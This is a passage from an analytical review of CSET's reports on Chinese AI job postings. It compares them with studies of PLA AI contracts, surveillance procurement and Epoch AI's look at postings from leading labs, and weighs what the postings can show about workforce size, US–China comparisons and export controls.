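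Peterson and colleagues point out that the surveillance postings cluster in the same three areas as China's surveillance industry. AI postings of all kinds cluster there too, so the match is weak evidence that the search found surveillance work. The Yangtze River Delta is a better test because it is home to the country's three largest surveillance companies, Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview. Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang together have 34 percent of surveillance postings. Anhui, the region's fourth member, has no more than Zhejiang's 7 percent, so the region's share is at most about 41 percent, which is also its share of AI postings. Either these companies advertised little on the sampled boards, or general demand for AI workers obscured their effect on the region's share.

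### Military contracts

In a later CSET report, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. (This number is unrelated to the similar count of 2,877 surveillance postings.) A contract notice names the winner and describes what the military is buying, so it is much more direct evidence of military demand than a university's job advertisement.

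McFaul and colleagues first searched for notices with AI-related keywords. They then classified each notice twice, once with a second set of keywords and once with an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations.

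The most successful state-owned company was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a military electronics maker, with 90 contracts. Its job postings could not have entered the 2023 report's military count, although at least two of its research institutes were on the Entity List by the end of 2022. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, against $170,000 for companies that do not report state ownership. But those other companies, which a filter based on military units and universities also misses, made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

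All of the Seven Sons won contracts, 114 in total. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won nine, though it had no job postings in the 2023 report. The contracts and postings cover different years, but this is still a good reason not to take a university's absence from the job boards as a sign that it does no military AI work.

The geography is also very different:

| Military-linked AI postings, 2021 | Headquarters of organisations with two or more AI contracts, 2023–2024 |
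|---|---|
| Fujian (24) | Beijing (97) |
| Yunnan (14) | Jiangsu (27) |
| Sichuan (11) | Sichuan (27) |
| Zhejiang (10) | Shaanxi (23) |
| Jiangxi (10) | Guangdong (20) |

Only Sichuan is in both columns. The contract data somewhat overstate Beijing's role, because many state-owned groups have their headquarters there but do the work elsewhere. They are still a better guide to the military AI industry than a map on which two institutes are enough to rank Fujian first.

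McFaul and colleagues could also look at change over time, which the single snapshot of job postings does not allow. They counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report a 16 percent increase, but their counts show an increase of 20 percent.

McFaul and colleagues' data also have gaps, since they exclude classified purchases and lack a set of notices from early 2023. About a quarter of the notices give no contract value, and the rest add up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The definition of AI is broad and covers hardware that might incorporate AI. The first keyword search included "human-machine" and "unmanned", two of the vaguer terms in the 2023 report. But McFaul and colleagues published their full keyword lists, so others can judge them.

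Research papers and patents can show how researchers build a system, which job advertisements seldom do. Reuters reviewed more than 80 such documents and found that Chinese military researchers had used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### Surveillance in procurement documents and company records

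For surveillance, the most useful later comparison is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. It combines procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements with tests of how Chinese AI models censor 200 politically sensitive images. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it. The researchers chose areas where AI use was changing fast or the risks to human rights were growing, so their cases show what Chinese authorities are doing in particular places, but not how common it is.

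In a 2023 procurement document, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, asked for a system to analyse camera and drone footage, detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gather. The work went to Baidu, the search engine company. The system can pass alarms to Pudong's "City Brain", a control centre that had links to at least 290,000 cameras, according to Western media reports from 2021. The buyer and the purpose are both on record. But if Baidu had advertised for a "computer vision engineer" to build the system, the job would have counted as an AI posting, but probably not as a surveillance one.

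Another example is iFlytek, a speech recognition company that developed Shanghai's "206 System", which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts and can help assess whether a suspect should be arrested. Ryan and colleagues report that 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using iFlytek's language model by October 2024. iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary that iFlytek executives still owned after it was sold, won 20 of the PLA contracts in the study by McFaul and colleagues. In the 2023 report, an iFlytek posting for a speech recognition engineer would count towards surveillance but never towards the military, and it would look the same as a posting from a firm that makes voice assistants.

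Some of the work takes place in universities. Since 2023, a state laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing has been developing language models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated aims is to monitor online public opinion in these languages. Minzu University is not among the 13 defense-affiliated universities, and the 2023 report would not identify its job postings as state work.

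Ryan and colleagues also read a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, who check posts that censorship software cannot judge reliably. Most required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). The work often included reporting the software's mistakes to help improve it. Some employers wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan. These jobs are part of how AI censorship works, but most would fall outside the technical teams CSET counts, so its surveillance figure would miss them even if it covered every job board in China.

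## Using the figures to compare China with the United States

The CSET postings are a poor basis for comparing China's AI workforce with America's. Peterson and colleagues place talent "at the core of the technological competition" between the two countries but give no figures for American postings. Gehlhaus and colleagues warned readers of the 2022 report against using the dataset for most direct comparisons. Although the occupational categories match, the samples differ because CSET's American data come from Lightcast, which gathers postings from across US job boards, while nearly all the Chinese data come from 51Job.

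Gehlhaus and colleagues make one exception, for the education that employers ask of technical workers, because they think 51Job is prominent enough in technical hiring to justify it.

### Education requirements

| | China, Technical Team 1 | US, Technical Team 1 | China, Technical Team 2 | US, Technical Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 61.3% | 60.0% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
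| Less than a bachelor's degree | 31.2% | 7.2% | 45.5% | 10.1% |
| No requirement recorded | 7.5% | 32.8% | 7.0% | 32.5% |
| Bachelor's or higher, among postings with a recorded requirement | 66% | 89% | 51% | 85% |

The first three rows come from the 2022 report, and the last follows from them.

About 60 percent of Technical Team 1 postings in each country ask for at least a bachelor's degree. Gehlhaus and colleagues conclude that employers in both countries treat the degree as a requirement for entry to these jobs. But a third of the American postings have no recorded requirement, against 7.5 percent of the Chinese ones. Without those postings, the share asking for at least a bachelor's degree is 66 percent in China and 89 percent in the United States.

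Comparing 61.3 with 60.0 percent assumes that every employer that listed no education requirement would hire someone without a degree. Comparing 66 with 89 percent assumes that these employers want degrees as often as the others do. Employers may omit the requirement because they are flexible or because they think it is obvious. Omissions may also be more common in American postings if Chinese job boards prompt employers to fill in an education field and many American ones do not.

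The second reading is probably closer to the truth. If all the Chinese employers with no recorded requirement wanted a degree, China's share would rise to 68.8 percent. The American share would still be higher if just 27 percent of the American employers with no recorded requirement also wanted one.

For Technical Team 2, Chinese employers in the sample were more willing than American ones to hire engineers and technicians without a bachelor's degree, regardless of the missing data. Even if every Chinese posting without a recorded requirement needed a degree, the share of Chinese postings requiring one would be 54.5 percent, still below the American minimum of 57.4 percent. Gehlhaus and colleagues also noticed this difference, and point to China's two- and three-year vocational colleges, whose qualifications resemble an American associate's degree.

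This is the most reliable comparison between the two countries in either CSET report, but it covers all 955,000 technical postings, most of which don't mention AI. Among the Technical Team 1 postings that do mention AI, 76 percent asked for at least a bachelor's degree, but CSET gives no equivalent figure for the United States. Some of the Chinese postings are also several years older than the American ones, which are from 2021.

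Gehlhaus and colleagues also give an American pay figure for reference, but note that it is not directly comparable. The typical advertised range for Technical Team 1 was 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a year, or about $28,700 to $43,000 after adjusting for lower prices in China. Americans in computer and mathematical occupations had median earnings of $97,540. The American figure covers everyone in those occupations, including people with decades of experience, while the Chinese postings were mostly for junior jobs, so the gap does not mean that the same job pays two or three times as much in the United States.

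### The danger of a single headline number

The dataset has three totals that someone could quote as the size of China's AI workforce: 2.1 million postings for jobs that could involve AI, 955,000 for technical jobs, and 58,229 for technical jobs that mention AI. The largest is 36 times the smallest. Reporting the middle figure as "a million AI workers" would be misleading because it counts job advertisements, only about 6 percent of which contain an AI keyword.

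Comparing the 955,000 with an American count of postings that mention AI would inflate China's figure about 16 times. The 58,229 is also unsuitable, because it would have roughly doubled if AMPLYFI had downloaded twice as many advertisements. None of the three totals is national, so none is comparable with a national total for the United States. Shares within each dataset are a better basis for comparison, provided that both countries' figures use the same keywords and cover similar job boards.

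Estimates of China's shortage of AI workers have the same weakness. Gehlhaus and colleagues cite a 2020 report in which China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security put the shortage at more than 5 million and warned that it could exceed 10 million by 2025. The ministry's definition included people who operate, maintain and manage AI systems as well as those who develop them. In July 2025, *China's AI Talent Shortage Tops Five Million, Report Says* (Lin, 2025) gave a similar figure from a research institute at the recruitment company Liepin. Yet by December 2025, applicants for AI jobs outnumbered openings on the platform Maimai. This surplus is hard to reconcile with a shortage of millions unless the sources define AI workers differently.

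### Promised follow-up work

Gehlhaus and colleagues said they would collect a second set of postings, which would add the job boards Zhipin and ChinaHR and show how demand changed from year to year. They also promised "more direct U.S.-China comparisons" later in the series.

The 2023 report contains neither. It includes the maps of regional, military and surveillance postings that CSET had promised, but they use the original 2021 data. In their conclusion, Peterson and colleagues suggest further research on specific employers, which they leave to "analysts in the AI policy field". CSET's web page on AI jobs lists the 2023 report but no later study of Chinese postings. This is only weak evidence that CSET dropped the plan, since it may have listed later work elsewhere.

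A second collection would have been valuable because demand changed so quickly that any ratio of Chinese to American demand based on the 2021 postings would soon have been out of date. AI postings in mainland China boomed in 2021 and 2022 and then fell sharply in 2023, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). CSET therefore collected its data early in a boom and published the 2023 report during a slump. Demand later recovered, and Caixin reported that there were more than eleven times as many new AI postings in Maimai's data in September 2025 as a year earlier.

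*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026) tracks the Chinese market over time. It uses 1.6 million job postings from 2016 to 2024 to measure demand for AI workers in each city and year, and links that demand to individual wages. The study covers only China, but a matching American series would allow a comparison of trends, which depends less on the absolute size of each sample.

### How others have used the report

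The 2023 report's influence on policy is hard to judge. Peterson and Luong, who co-wrote it, have both testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Peterson spoke at a hearing on how China educates and trains its workforce, according to CSET. Luong discussed Chinese investment in AI about two months after the report came out, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024).

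Luong told the commission that policymakers need "accurate, evidence-based assessments" of China's technological power. She pointed to publications, citations and participation in top conferences as evidence that China had become a leader in AI research. She thought it was hard to compare how innovative Chinese and American AI firms are. The two appearances show that people in Washington heard from the authors, but not that anyone there relied on the job postings.

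The 2023 report's findings can change when others summarize them. AMPLYFI's announcement of the report, for example, gives the regional figures correctly but refers to AI talent and "its concentration in the defence and surveillance sectors". Peterson and colleagues found no such concentration. Military and surveillance postings together make up only about 5 percent of the AI postings.

### A comparison of leading AI companies

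In a more recent study, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) compare the two countries on a much smaller scale. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They compared job postings from six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) with postings from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which they treat as the leading American labs.

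This design avoids some of CSET's problems. All ten companies are known to develop advanced AI, so the results depend much less on a keyword list that might pick up postings about packaging robots. To compare experience requirements, Wu and colleagues took technical postings directly from each company's careers site instead of a job board, all on 23 June 2026.

The American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese companies for 1.6. As with CSET's education figures, the size of the gap depends on how postings with no stated requirement are counted. Wu and colleagues counted them as zero years. When they used only postings with an explicit figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American one stayed at 5.5, which narrowed the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. A note under their chart describes a different rule, which leaves out postings with no stated requirement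 unless they are for campus recruitment. It is fairly clear that the American labs asked for more experience, but "about two to four years" more is a better summary than either number alone.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to university recruitment, which the Chinese government encourages. Campus postings make up nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' engineering jobs, and ByteDance has a programme aimed at students and recent graduates. This supports one of Gehlhaus and colleagues' explanations for the many junior jobs in CSET's data, which is that Chinese employers really do advertise more of them. The pattern does not hold across the whole market, since most of the AI jobs in 51Job's 2026 report required at least five years of experience.

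The Chinese jobs were also more spread out. About 85 percent of the American labs' postings were in San Francisco. In China, 63 percent of the postings with a stated location listed Beijing, and 93 percent listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. In CSET's data, by contrast, Beijing had only 7.8 percent of AI postings and Shenzhen came second.

The choice of companies explains much of the contrast. Epoch AI's six companies have their headquarters in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, and the sample leaves out Tencent and Huawei, two of the largest technology companies in Shenzhen. Epoch AI's data show where a few leading developers wanted staff, so they can't substitute for CSET's data on where a wide range of employers wanted technical workers. The pooled percentages also hide differences between companies. DeepSeek, for example, has little effect on them because it had only 47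 postings, about 3 percent of the total.

Wu and colleagues checked some of their results against company accounts, which CSET could not easily do for thousands of employers. For example, the sales and marketing postings at Z.ai and MiniMax matched each company's sources of revenue. Most of Z.ai's postings were for selling to businesses, and almost three quarters of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax's were mostly for marketing, and about 70 percent of its revenue came from consumer products.

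The study also has limits. It covers a single point in time and compares ten companies rather than two national workforces. Epoch AI published it in a newsletter for more informal and opinionated work. Either Wu or the language model Claude Opus 4.8 translated the postings.

A good national comparison would apply Epoch AI's approach to many more employers. Researchers would collect postings in both countries over the same period, use one definition of an AI job, and publish the results with and without the postings that lack information. They would also need to repeat the collection to distinguish a temporary boom in one country from a permanent lead.

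### What the postings can say about export controls

The United States has tried to keep its technology out of China's military and surveillance industries. Peterson and colleagues' main policy argument in the 2023 report is that these efforts could have only a limited effect on China's AI ambitions if China can train good specialists and keep the ones who build and run its own systems.

The argument is reasonable, but the posting counts do little to support it. They measure how many workers employers want, while the argument depends on how many good workers China has. A high count could mean that Chinese AI is expanding quickly, or that employers cannot find the people they need, which would weaken the argument.

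Gehlhaus and colleagues note a risk that many lower-tier Chinese universities lack the resources to teach AI properly, so the growing number of AI degree programmes does not measure how well China trains its specialists.

The evidence on whether China keeps its specialists is mixed. Gehlhaus and colleagues cite CSET research showing that most Chinese students who earn science and engineering doctorates in the United States stay there, but also other work suggesting that more graduates had begun to return. One study they cite found that a Chinese programme to recruit young scientists from abroad had trouble attracting the very best but did relatively well with the next tier, especially those struggling to get funding in the West.

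More recent reports suggest that Chinese AI researchers are returning to China. MIT Technology Review (2024) reported that more AI researchers were working in their home countries than abroad in 2022, a reversal from 2019. That result covers researchers from many countries, so it does not establish how many Chinese researchers stayed in China or went back. The journalists Rai and Droulers (2025) described experienced engineers who had left Silicon Valley companies for jobs in China, but individual cases cannot show how common such moves are. A proper test of the argument would follow Chinese AI graduates for several years and record where they work.

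A country with plenty of specialists may still depend on foreign hardware, and the text of job postings is more useful than their number for detecting this. Wu and colleagues found a ByteDance posting for an engineer to speed up its language models using CUDA, the software for programming chips made by the American company Nvidia. They take this as clear evidence that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia chips. In another posting, ByteDance gave priority to people who knew Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and Z.ai advertised that it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips.

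That image model has 16 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Z.ai's largest models. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely for the first and most demanding stage of training large ones. If so, American chip restrictions could still slow Chinese developers that have all the engineers they need. The postings do not show how many chips of each kind the companies have, so they cannot be used to measure that effect.
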